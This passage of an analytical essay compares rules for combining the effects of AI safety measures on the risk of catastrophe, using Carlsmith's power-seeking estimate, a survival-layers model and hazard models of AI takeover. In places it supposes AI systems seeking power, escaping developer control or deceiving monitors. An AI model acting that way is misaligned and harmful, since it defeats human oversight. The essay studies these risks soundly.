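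The choice can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a safety measure cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 48% in one world and from 20% to 10% in another. It works better in the second world if we compare the risks, since it halves the risk there and cuts it by only 40% in the first, but it works better in the first if we compare the chances of survival, which it multiplies by 2.6 there and by 1.125 in the second. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* finds reversals like this in data on deaths after Covid-19 and on bankruptcy after treatment for melanoma.

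Sheps's advice about harms matters most when other measures are working well. A policy that speeds up an international AI race might ruin a quarter of the futures that would otherwise be safe. At the forecaster's baseline, it would lower the chance of survival from 20% to 15% and raise the risk from 80% to 85%, which looks minor. If A and B have already cut the risk to 24%, and neither protects against the new danger, the same policy would lower survival from 76% to 57% and raise the risk to 43%. Multiplying 24% by the policy's baseline risk ratio of 85/80 would give only 25.5%.

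### Carlsmith's six steps

Published estimates of AI risk often multiply probabilities too, but most multiply the probabilities of steps towards catastrophe rather than the effects of safety measures. The best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. It estimates the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened.

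| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
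| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A proportional cut to any factor reduces the product by the same proportion. Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the overall risk to 2.6%, and halving two of them leaves 1.3%. The effect of a cut in percentage points depends on how large the probability was to begin with. Taking 20 points off one of the 40% steps halves the risk, but taking 20 points off the last step reduces it by only a fifth.

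This arithmetic leaves out catastrophes that don't go through all six steps. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for these. If we add 1.5 points, the total is 6.6%, and halving the probability of one step lowers it to 4.1%. That is a cut of 39% instead of 50%, because the added 1.5 points stay the same.

Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact figure. Low and high guesses for each step gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

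### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If powerful systems do arrive, humanity might survive because their goals don't lead them to destroy it (alignment) or because people can detect and disable the ones that would (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four failure probabilities, each given that the earlier layers have failed. They work through several sets of assumptions:

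| Character | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

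They argue from this that the risk is hard to keep below 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity still leaves a 20% chance of facing extremely powerful AI. Getting the total risk down to 5% then requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight would work.

They also confuse the two ratios that Sheps distinguished, writing that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. In fact the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34%, which differ by a factor of 2.9.

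In this model, a safety measure lowers a layer's probability of failure. For the moderate optimist, raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 75% halves the alignment layer's probability of failure, which halves the total risk. For the pessimist, the same 25-point increase lowers that probability from 90% to 65%, which reduces the total risk by only 28%.

### Conditional does not mean independent

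Multiplying the factors in either model doesn't assume independence, a common complaint, as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose that AI safety is easy in half of all futures and hard in the other half. Alignment fails in 20% of the easy futures and 80% of the hard ones, and so does oversight, with no other connection between them. Each fails half the time overall, so treating them as independent gives a 25% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 34%, the average of 4% in easy futures and 64% in hard ones. Multiplying conditional factors gives the same result. Once alignment has failed, the future is probably a hard one, so the chance that oversight fails as well is 68%, and 0.5 × 0.68 is 34%.

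Cappelen and colleagues are partly responsible for the complaint, because they write that survival depends on whether the holes in the layers are independent, and that the challenges facing each layer are "structurally independent". But their calculation does not require independence, and they acknowledge elsewhere that a conflict between humans and AI systems would make both alignment and oversight harder.

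However, a forecaster who uses the product to evaluate an intervention can reintroduce the assumption of independence. Suppose that a new training method prevents every alignment failure in the easy futures and none in the hard ones, so alignment fails 40% of the time instead of 50%. A forecaster who leaves the oversight factor at 68% will estimate the new risk at 27%. The actual risk is 32%, because all the remaining alignment failures are in hard futures, where oversight fails 80% of the time. The 68% was correct before the intervention, but the intervention raised it to 80%. Similarly, a proportional cut to an early step in Carlsmith's estimate reduces the total by the same proportion only if the later probabilities don't change.

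### Grossi's criticism

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises the four-layer model as "linear" and argues that its layers depend on one another. The best way to control powerful AI may be to use other AI systems, which works only if those systems are aligned. If half of the promising oversight methods rely on aligned AI, that half becomes useless once alignment has failed. The moderate optimist's chance of successful oversight then drops from 50% to 25%, and the probability of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of 50%. If another share of the methods depends on a successful ban, the probability of destruction rises to 10.4%.

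Grossi concedes that none of this changes the equation, which gives Cappelen and colleagues a good reply. Their 50% was already the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed, so methods that need aligned AI should never have contributed to it. Anyone persuaded by Grossi should enter a lower number for the last layer and multiply as before. The particular numbers also depend on how the methods are sorted into types, because each type of oversight is given equal probability.

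Grossi's point about failed attempts is harder to answer. An attempt to ban AI research might dry up funding without stopping progress altogether. If powerful AI then arrived anyway, researchers would understand it less well and have worse tools for overseeing it. For the moderate optimist, a campaign that raised the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 60% would lower the risk from 6.25% to 5% if nothing else changed. But if a failed campaign also raised the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 62.5%, the risk would return to 6.25%.

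Cappelen and colleagues could include this effect by making the oversight factor depend on whether anyone attempted a ban. Their paper also describes an interaction in the opposite direction, in which better oversight makes a ban less likely. In their scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since no disaster occurs, nobody bans further development, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. The model can represent either interaction, but then neither the campaign nor the technology has a single risk ratio that a forecaster could multiply by the others.

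### Long products

Grossi also points out that there may be more than four layers. Adding a catch-all layer for unknown ways to survive, with a 50% chance of success, would halve the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. If that layer turned out to contain four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be 0.4%. These estimates differ only in the number of layers counted, not in any fact about AI.

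Nate Soares had made a similar objection, which he called the multi-stage fallacy, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that people like to sound reasonably uncertain about each step, which pulls every probability towards 50% and the product of n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* applies the objection to a five-stage argument, in which 90% confidence at every stage gives an overall probability of 59%, and 80% gives about a third.

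Multiplying the probabilities is correct, but according to Soares, people don't adjust the later steps enough. If the first few steps towards catastrophe have all happened, some underlying cause is probably driving them, and the remaining steps should look much more likely than they do today. Soares's probabilities for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares's off-the-cuff numbers for the six-step version came to 69%, and Soares took the gap as a sign of having made the same mistake.

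Carlsmith had anticipated part of this and included a three-step version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from the original six steps. But he already had the six-step figures in mind and tried to keep the versions consistent, so the match is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't determine the answer.

Soares proposes a better check, writing survival as a list of requirements too. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who assigns these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without meeting all three requirements, and that some predictions do deserve a low probability because they have many parts, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck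 by lightning during a shark attack. If one underlying factor connects several steps, Carlsmith would make that factor a separate step.

The same problem affects lists of safety measures. Suppose that each of ten measures, used alone, would cut an 80% risk by a fifth. Multiplying their effects leaves a risk of 8.6%, and twenty such measures would leave 0.9%. Those figures are right only if the tenth or twentieth measure still stops a fifth of the catastrophes that got past all the others. Those catastrophes are likely to be the hardest to stop, so a forecaster who keeps applying the one-fifth cut will underestimate the remaining risk, and by a larger factor as the list grows.

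## Multiplying the odds

The odds rule converts the baseline to odds, multiplies by each measure's odds ratio, and converts the answer back to a probability. If o is the baseline odds and k₁, k₂ and so on are the odds ratios, the joint odds are

o × k₁ × k₂ × …

and the joint risk is these odds divided by one plus these odds. The forecaster's baseline odds are 4, and the odds ratios are 1/6 for A and 3/13 for B. The joint odds are therefore 4 × 1/6 × 3/13 = 0.154, which is a risk of 13.3%. Multiplying the risk ratios gave 24%. When two measures both lower the risk, the odds rule always gives the lower answer of the two.

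Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are zero at a risk of 50%, positive above it and negative below. A risk of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. A subtracts 1.79 and B subtracts 1.47, which leaves log-odds of −1.87, the same 13.3% risk as before.

A graph of probability against log-odds is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A fixed push along the log-odds scale therefore moves the probability most near 50%. Here is what halving the odds does at different baselines:

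| Baseline | After halving the odds | Cut in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.50 |

### Staying between 0% and 100%

Any positive odds convert to a probability between 0% and 100%, so the odds rule never produces an impossible answer like the −16% from adding the effects of three measures or the 156% from multiplying survival chances. Under the odds rule, including the same third measure, which alone would cut the risk from 80% to 56%, lowers the joint risk to 4.7%.

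The rule also gives the same answer whether the forecaster counts catastrophes or survivals, because swapping the two outcomes only inverts the odds ratio, as Colnet and colleagues note. The forecaster's odds of survival start at 1/4. A multiplies them by 6 and B by 13/3, giving odds of 6.5, or an 86.7% chance of survival. The risk is therefore 13.3%, as before, and the forecaster doesn't have to settle Sheps's question of whether to count the living or the dead.

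These are good properties for a formula, but they aren't evidence about how safety measures work. In the earlier example, two independent dangers together give a 75% risk, and removing either one leaves 50%. Each removal has an odds ratio of 1/3, so the odds rule predicts a 25% risk after both, but the correct answer is still 0%.

### A threshold with noise

The odds rule is exactly right in the following causal model. Suppose that every future has a danger score. Careless developers, weak laws and other conditions each add a little to the score, and each safety measure subtracts a fixed amount. A catastrophe happens if the score plus a random term, which stands for everything the forecaster can't see, is above zero. If the random term follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one), a score of x gives a probability of catastrophe of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The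 log-odds are then x, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

In this story, each measure prevents the catastrophes that lie closest above the threshold. Of the forecaster's 80 catastrophes, B, the weaker measure, prevents the nearest 32. A prevents the same 32 and the next eight. Together they also prevent 26.7 that neither could prevent alone, which leaves 13.3. The measures are therefore completely redundant for the nearest 32, but both are needed to prevent the additional 26.7.

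At a very high baseline, catastrophes that only both measures together can prevent outnumber those that one measure could prevent alone. Suppose the baseline is 99% and each of two measures alone would lower it to 90%. If they blocked separate scenarios, using both would leave a 81% risk. The odds rule leaves 45%, because in the threshold story, 45 of every 100 futures hold a catastrophe that is prevented only when both measures are in place. A pessimist who multiplies odds is therefore assuming that measures that achieve little separately achieve far more together.

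The logistic shape is also an assumption. Many small, independent influences tend to add up to a normal distribution instead. Using normal noise hardly changes the result for A and B, giving a joint risk of 12.6%, but in the 99% example it gives 59% instead of 45%.

*Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) derives a constant odds ratio for drugs from similar premises. It assumes that the log-odds of a bad outcome rise linearly with some effect in the body, and that a drug changes this effect by an amount that depends on the dose. The odds ratio then doesn't depend on the patient's baseline risk. In the paper's simulation settings, a dose of 100 units has an odds ratio of 0.128 for every patient. It cuts a 5% risk to 0.7%, a 50% risk to 11% and a 95% risk to 71%, so the drop in percentage points is largest for patients at moderate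 risk.

Wang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis for others to test and acknowledged that it depends strongly on the models they assumed. They also considered a drug that causes a separate harm. With their settings, the drug would raise a patient's total risk from 1.3% to 4.1%, even though the same dose would help patients at higher risk. The overall odds ratio is then no longer constant, and the same would be true of a safety measure that introduces a new danger.

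### The logistic success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularised the S-shaped curve among people who worry about AI. His 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is about a start-up whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. Amber, an investor, wants the security expert Coral to give the company's careless boss some tips. Amber argues that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good.

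Coral replies that the distances on the curve are in "multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Coral would see more point in helping a project with a 15% chance, which might reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that 15% chance to 47%.

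On this view, a measure can look useless and still be an essential part of a solution. Million-to-one odds need nine fivefold improvements to pass even. The first eight raise the chance of success to 28%, and the ninth raises it to 66%. But that result depends on the extreme tail of the curve, which forecasters know very little about. If the noise is normally distributed, and nine measures each produce the same shift as the one that turned 1,000,000 to 1 into 200,000 to 1, the chance of success reaches only 4%. Coral says only that success "often" follows a logistic curve, and Yudkowsky gives no data on real projects to show the curve's shape.

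By 2022, Yudkowsky had come to think humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI. He proposed that people score their efforts by how much they raise the log-odds of survival, and he called the units "dignity" because he thought humanity could still die with more dignity or less. Doubling the odds scores one bit, so a project that raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% scores about as much as one that raises it from 33% to 50%. He published the proposal on April Fools' Day and left readers to decide how seriously to take it.

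Log-odds work better as a unit of measurement than as a quantity to maximise. Suppose a plan is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is higher than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the average of the two log-odds corresponds to a 0.32% chance, so anyone maximising expected log-odds would reject the better plan. A defender of log-odds can answer that the final aim is still the probability of survival, and that log-odds are a short-run guide for when the chances are tiny and useful steps can build on one another.

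### Do odds ratios carry over?

The odds rule works only if A's odds ratio stays the same once B has lowered the baseline risk. Epidemiologists call an effect measure "portable" if it stays the same across groups with different baseline risks, and they disagree about whether the odds ratio is more portable than the risk ratio.

In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) want researchers to stop using the risk ratio as their main measure of effect. In one of their invented examples, 77% of lung-cancer patients smoke at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of other people, which gives an odds ratio of 2.42. If those shares stay fixed while the proportion of people with cancer rises from 10% to 90%, the odds ratio stays the same but the risk ratio falls from 2.24 to 1.11. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because when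 90% of people have cancer, those who smoke less or not at all have an 83% risk, and multiplying that by more than about 1.2 would push it above 100%.

*Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu, Greenland and colleagues, 2021) calls the argument circular, because Doi and colleagues assume a constant odds ratio and then find that the odds ratio is constant. Assuming a constant risk ratio instead makes the odds ratio vary. If A always halves the risk, its odds ratio is 0.17 at a baseline of 80% and 0.44 at a baseline of 20%. There is also no general reason for the two shares of smokers to stay fixed. If some new cause gave cancer to smokers and non-smokers alike, the share of smokers among the patients would fall.

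Doi and colleagues also analysed 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database, a large library of medical reviews. They found no association between a trial's odds ratio and how common the outcome was, whereas risk ratios moved towards 1 as outcomes became more common. *Accounting for Heterogeneity in Relative Treatment Effects for Use in Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives more limited support. In its example, adding baseline risk to a model that already measured effects in log-odds did not improve the fit.

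But the 140,620 trials tested thousands of different treatments, and mixing them could hide a pattern within each treatment. *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared only trials from the same meta-analysis. In nearly half of 40,243 meta-analyses, the correlation between the odds ratio and baseline risk was above 0.5 or below −0.5. It was usually negative, meaning that trials with a higher baseline risk tended to have a lower odds ratio. If safety measures behave like this, A's odds ratio will be closer to 1 when B has already lowered the risk, and the joint risk will be above 13.3%.

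These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Xiao and colleagues included meta-analyses with as few as three trials, and with three trials a rank correlation stronger than 0.5 occurs by chance a third of the time. The correlations are also biased towards negative values, because when the untreated patients in a trial happen to do unusually badly, the measured baseline rises and the odds ratio falls. Xiao and colleagues recognise that measured baselines cause this kind of problem, and they recommend a model that estimates the baseline and the effect jointly.

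In their 2021 reply, Xiao and colleagues compared the risk ratio and the odds ratio in 20,198 meta-analyses and concluded that neither is universally portable. The risk ratio is more portable in the stroke data from Colnet and colleagues, where it is the same in both groups of patients while the odds ratio is 0.60 in one and 0.55 in the other. In *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), Doi's team reworked their critics' examples and maintained that the odds ratio is independent of baseline risk.

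Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a treatment that raises a risk from 96% to 99.5%, which they consider a small effect that the odds ratio of 8.3 makes look dramatic. That may be fair for a minor illness, but if the outcome is human extinction, few people would call a fall in the chance of survival from 4% to 0.5% small.

The evidence is too mixed for a forecaster to assume that either ratio is always constant. It is also weakest at high baselines like the forecaster's 80%. Wang and colleagues point out that trials usually exclude the most severely ill patients, so researchers rarely know whether the risk ratio stays constant above a risk of 50%.

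### Easy worlds and hard worlds

The odds ratio has another awkward property, which matters most to forecasters who are unsure how difficult AI safety is. Suppose an easy world with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a hard world with a 90% risk are equally likely, and a safety measure has an odds ratio of 1/3 in both. In the easy world, it cuts the odds from 1/9 to 1/27, leaving a risk of 3.6%. In the hard world, it cuts them from 9 to 3, leaving a risk of 75%.

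| | Easy world | Hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| One measure | 3.6% | 75% | 39.3% |
| Two such measures | 1.2% | 50% | 25.6% |

The average risk falls from 50% to 39.3%, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.65. The measure's odds ratio is therefore 0.65 overall, even though it is 1/3 in each world. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, meaning that the overall effect isn't a weighted average of the effects in the subgroups. The overall risk difference and risk ratio are both weighted averages. The measure cuts risk by 6.4 percentage points in the easy world and 15 in the hard one, and the overall cut of 10.7 is halfway between them. The risk ratio is 0.36 in the easy world and 0.83 in the hard one. The overall ratio of 0.79 gives the hard world nine times the weight because its baseline risk is nine times as high.

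In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Campbell and Jansen (2026) show how the same thing distorts medical meta-analyses. In their invented example, smokers have a 50% risk of lung disease and non-smokers have a 12% risk, and a treatment has an odds ratio of 0.61 in both groups. In a trial with equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, the overall odds ratio is 0.65, which is 15% weaker in log-odds. They suspect the bias is usually small compared with sampling error, but advise researchers to watch for it when baselines differ by more than one or two units of log-odds. The easy and hard worlds differ by 4.4 units, and the effect in log-odds is 60% weaker overall than in either world.

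A forecaster who ignores this will go wrong even if the odds rule holds perfectly in each world. Applying the odds ratio of 1/3 directly to the average risk of 50% gives 25%, when the correct answer is 39.3%. With two such measures, the same shortcut gives 10% and the correct answer is 25.6%. Starting from the overall odds ratio doesn't work either, because using 0.65 twice gives 29.5%. The forecaster has to apply both measures within each world and average the probabilities at the end. (Whether safeguards also fail together in hard worlds is a separate problem.)

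An estimate of 50% is therefore not enough information to use the odds rule. One person may say 50% because they think the risk is 50% in every plausible world, and another because they think it is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If both believe that a safety measure multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1/3 whatever the true risk is, the first should expect a remaining risk of 25% and the second 39.3%.

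Suppose the second person then learns which world is real. In either case, the measure's odds ratio changes from 0.65 to 1/3, and its value in Yudkowsky's units rises from 0.6 bits to 1.6, although only the person's knowledge has changed. The cut in percentage points also changes, to 6.4 or 15 depending on the world, but these average to the original 10.7.

Critics and defenders of the odds ratio disagree about how much this matters. Xiao and colleagues consider it a reason not to use the odds ratio to summarise a trial. *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* describes it as an expected result of mixing people with different risks, not a bias. Both 1/3 and 0.65 are correct. The mistake is to estimate one and use it where the other is needed, which is easy to do when an expert gives an odds ratio without saying whether it already averages over easy and hard worlds.

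### Evidence also multiplies odds

No theorem establishes that the effects of two safety measures multiply on the odds scale, though people used to Bayesian reasoning may find the odds rule natural because Bayes' theorem multiplies odds too. In Bayes' theorem, the odds of a hypothesis after some evidence are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. It can be proved that the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true.

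Doi and colleagues start their derivation from Bayes' theorem and recommend interpreting an odds ratio much like the likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test. But a positive test result changes a doctor's belief about whether the patient is ill, while a treatment changes whether the patient gets ill.

Suppose researchers run a safety test that an AI system would pass 75% of the time in the easy world and 25% in the hard one. A pass cuts the odds of being in the hard world from 1 to 1/3, so the probability of the hard world falls to 25% and the estimated risk of catastrophe falls from 50% to 30%. A fail would raise the estimate to 70%. The two results are equally likely, so the average estimate after the test is still 50%. By contrast, the safety measure with an odds ratio of 1/3 lowers the average to 39.3%. The test can reduce risk only if somebody acts on the result, perhaps by delaying a system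 that fails, and the forecaster then needs to estimate what the delay would do in each world.

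## Cutting the cumulative hazard

The hazard rule converts the baseline to a cumulative hazard, multiplies it by each measure's hazard ratio, and converts the answer back to a probability. If H is the baseline hazard and g₁, g₂ and so on are the hazard ratios, the joint risk is

1 − e^(−H × g₁ × g₂ × …)

The forecaster's 80% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.609, and the hazard ratios are 0.317 for A and 0.406 for B. Multiplying all three gives a cumulative hazard of 0.208, or a risk of 18.7%. That is between the 13.3% from multiplying odds ratios and the 24% from multiplying risk ratios. Adding a third measure that would leave a 56% risk on its own lowers the combined risk to 10.0%.

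The earlier derivation of P = 1 − e^(−H) assumed a constant rate, but the formula also holds if the rate changes over time, because P depends only on the total hazard, H. A 75% risk leaves a 25% chance of survival, so e^(−H) = 1/4 and H = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

### Stopping incidents or removing a source

Suppose dangerous incidents, such as an AI system trying to escape its developer's control, arrive at random and independently, and each one causes a catastrophe unless a safeguard stops it. A cumulative hazard of 1.609 means an average of 1.609 incidents per future. Of every 100 futures, 20 contain none, 32 contain one and 48 contain at least two.

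To halve the risk, A has to stop 68% of incidents, because a future with several incidents is safe only if A stops them all. B has to stop 59% to achieve its own risk reduction. If B also stops 59% of the incidents that get past A, then 13% get past both, and the joint risk is 18.7%. This calculation applies the Bliss assumption to incidents instead of whole futures. Multiplying risk ratios gives a higher joint risk because it treats each future that would end in catastrophe as a single threat that a measure either blocks or doesn't.

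Some measures instead remove one source of danger and leave the others unchanged, as a ban on one type of AI system might. Hazards from separate sources add, so removing a source means subtracting its hazard. The two independent dangers in the earlier example each contribute a hazard of ln 2, or 0.693, for a total of 1.386 and a risk of 75%. Subtracting both leaves a risk of 0%, the correct answer, which multiplying risks or odds did not give.

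The reductions from A and B can't both be subtracted in full. A removes 1.099 of the hazard and B removes 0.956, a total of 2.054, but the starting hazard is only 1.609. (Subtracting hazards is the same as multiplying survival chances, so this is the same problem as the earlier 156% chance of survival.) If both measures work by removing sources, at least 0.445 of the hazard must come from sources that both would remove. Depending on how much more they overlap, the joint risk could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

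A forecaster who says that two measures "each cut the hazard" must therefore also explain how they cut it. The 18.7% figure is correct if both measures act on the same stream of incidents and each stops a fixed share of the incidents that reach it.

### The AI Futures Project's example

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, considers the takeoff from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It estimates that at full speed, this takeoff would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under a "safety case" regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it, the risk would fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Other researchers have since built on these two figures.

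The AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It adds that with three leading companies, the 40% works out at roughly 1% a month. Adding the hazards from three companies at 1% a month each for 18 months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.54, which is a risk of 42%. If the regime slowed the takeoff to 30 months at the same monthly rate, the sum would be 0.9 and the risk 59%. A monthly limit therefore does little to limit the total risk unless the number of months is also limited.

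### Gan's stock of safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan turned this example into a series of models in November 2026. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a company that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. At each moment, the hazard is

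λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a system with capability F in use. The second is the step hazard, which comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each unit of capability gained, so its monthly rate is k(F) times the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero and reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard of every later system.

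This provides a mechanism for the hazard rule. Contributions to knowledge add, so their effects on the hazard multiply, because e^(−(S₁ + S₂)) equals e^(−S₁) × e^(−S₂). If A and B both worked by adding knowledge before the danger began, A would contribute 1.15 units and B 0.90. The total of 2.05 would cut the hazard to 13% of its original level, which would bring the risk down to 18.7%.

Effort counts only through the knowledge it produces, though, so two teams that make the same discovery contribute it once. Gan also assumes diminishing returns to computing power. Raising safety research from 5% to 10% of a company's computing power makes knowledge grow 21% faster, but going from 10% to 15% adds only another 16% of the original rate. Two grants that each pay for five percentage points would achieve less together than the sum of their separate contributions to S. Using the single factor e^(−S)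 also implies that all knowledge helps against all of the hazard. That might be truer of a method for detecting deceptive AI systems than of a lock on a biology laboratory.

Gan quantifies the effect of safety research by treating the fall in risk from 75% to 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual level. For the pause to lower the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, knowledge must grow by 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A year of research multiplies later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, which reduces 1.386 to 0.493. Running existing systems during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

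Five of the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments: the 18 months, the 75%, the 40%, the three companies and the limit of about one year's delay (the time China would need to catch up). Gan assumes that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard, that three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability range, and that computing power doubles every six months. The monthly figure of 0.086 follows from these inputs, so it can't be evidence for them. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

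Treating the regime as a pause is also a strong assumption. The AI Futures Project expects safety cases to encourage companies to use safer designs and withdraw systems caught misbehaving. In Gan's fit, the whole improvement comes from a year of extra knowledge. If some of the improvement came from those other changes, the productivity of safety research would be lower than 0.086 a month.

### From a 75% baseline to a 25% one

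Many people put the risk far below 75%, so Gan also needed to know what the same regime would do from a lower baseline. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses 25%, the probability that the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan assumes that the regime cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion. The hazard ratio is 0.511/1.386, or 0.368. A 25% risk is a hazard of 0.288, which falls to 0.106, leaving a risk of 10.1%. Every other rule gives a different answer:

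| What stays constant | Value | Risk left from 25% | Risk left from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 0.222 | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| Hazard ratio | 0.368 | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| Risk ratio | 0.533 | 13.3% | 2.7% |
| Risk difference | 35 points | −10% | −30% |
| Amount of hazard removed | 0.875 | −80% | −128% |

The last column shows that the choice of ratio can matter even at a low baseline. Earlier, the three ratios gave similar joint risks at low baselines because the effects of A and B were stated as risk ratios at those baselines. Here the effect comes from a judgment about a 75% risk, where the three ratios differ widely, so applying them to a low baseline gives different answers. For someone who starts at 5%, the risk ratio gives an answer more than twice as high as the odds ratio does.

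These predictions also apply to combinations of interventions. If other measures had already lowered the risk from 75% to 25%, the same table would give the rival estimates for adding the regime.

The right row depends on why the baseline is lower. One person may say 25% because they expect dangerous incidents to be about a fifth as frequent as the AI Futures Project's example implies. If the regime stops the same share of incidents as in the example, their risk falls to 10.1%. Another person may say 25% because they see a one in three chance that the example's 75% is right and expect no danger otherwise. The regime then lowers their risk to a third of 40%, or 13.3%, which matches the risk ratio method.

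A third paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), matches the hazard rule but isn't independent evidence for it, because Gan builds the model's lower-risk case by scaling down the hazard. In the paper, a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 51% in the higher-risk case and from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk one. Applying the first case's proportional cut in cumulative hazard to the second predicts 13.8%.

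### When one fact decides the outcome

A hazard is a natural way to describe danger from repeated exposure. If thousands of copies of an AI system run every day, each day brings new chances of failure, and a monitor that catches a fixed share of the failures cuts the hazard by the same share.

A single cumulative hazard describes the risk poorly if the main uncertainty is about one fact, such as whether a training method gives AI systems the goals their developers intended. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the method works, in which case nothing goes wrong. If it doesn't work, the cumulative hazard is 10 and catastrophe is practically certain, so the overall risk is 75%. A measure that halves the hazard in every future would lower it from 10 to 5 where the method has failed, which still means a 99.3% chance of catastrophe. The overall risk would fall only to 74.5%. A forecaster who converted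 the original 75% to a cumulative hazard of ln 4 and halved it would have predicted 50%.

The same forecaster would underrate anything that makes the method more likely to work. Raising that chance from 25% to 50% lowers the risk to 50%, even though incidents still arrive just as fast in futures where the method fails.

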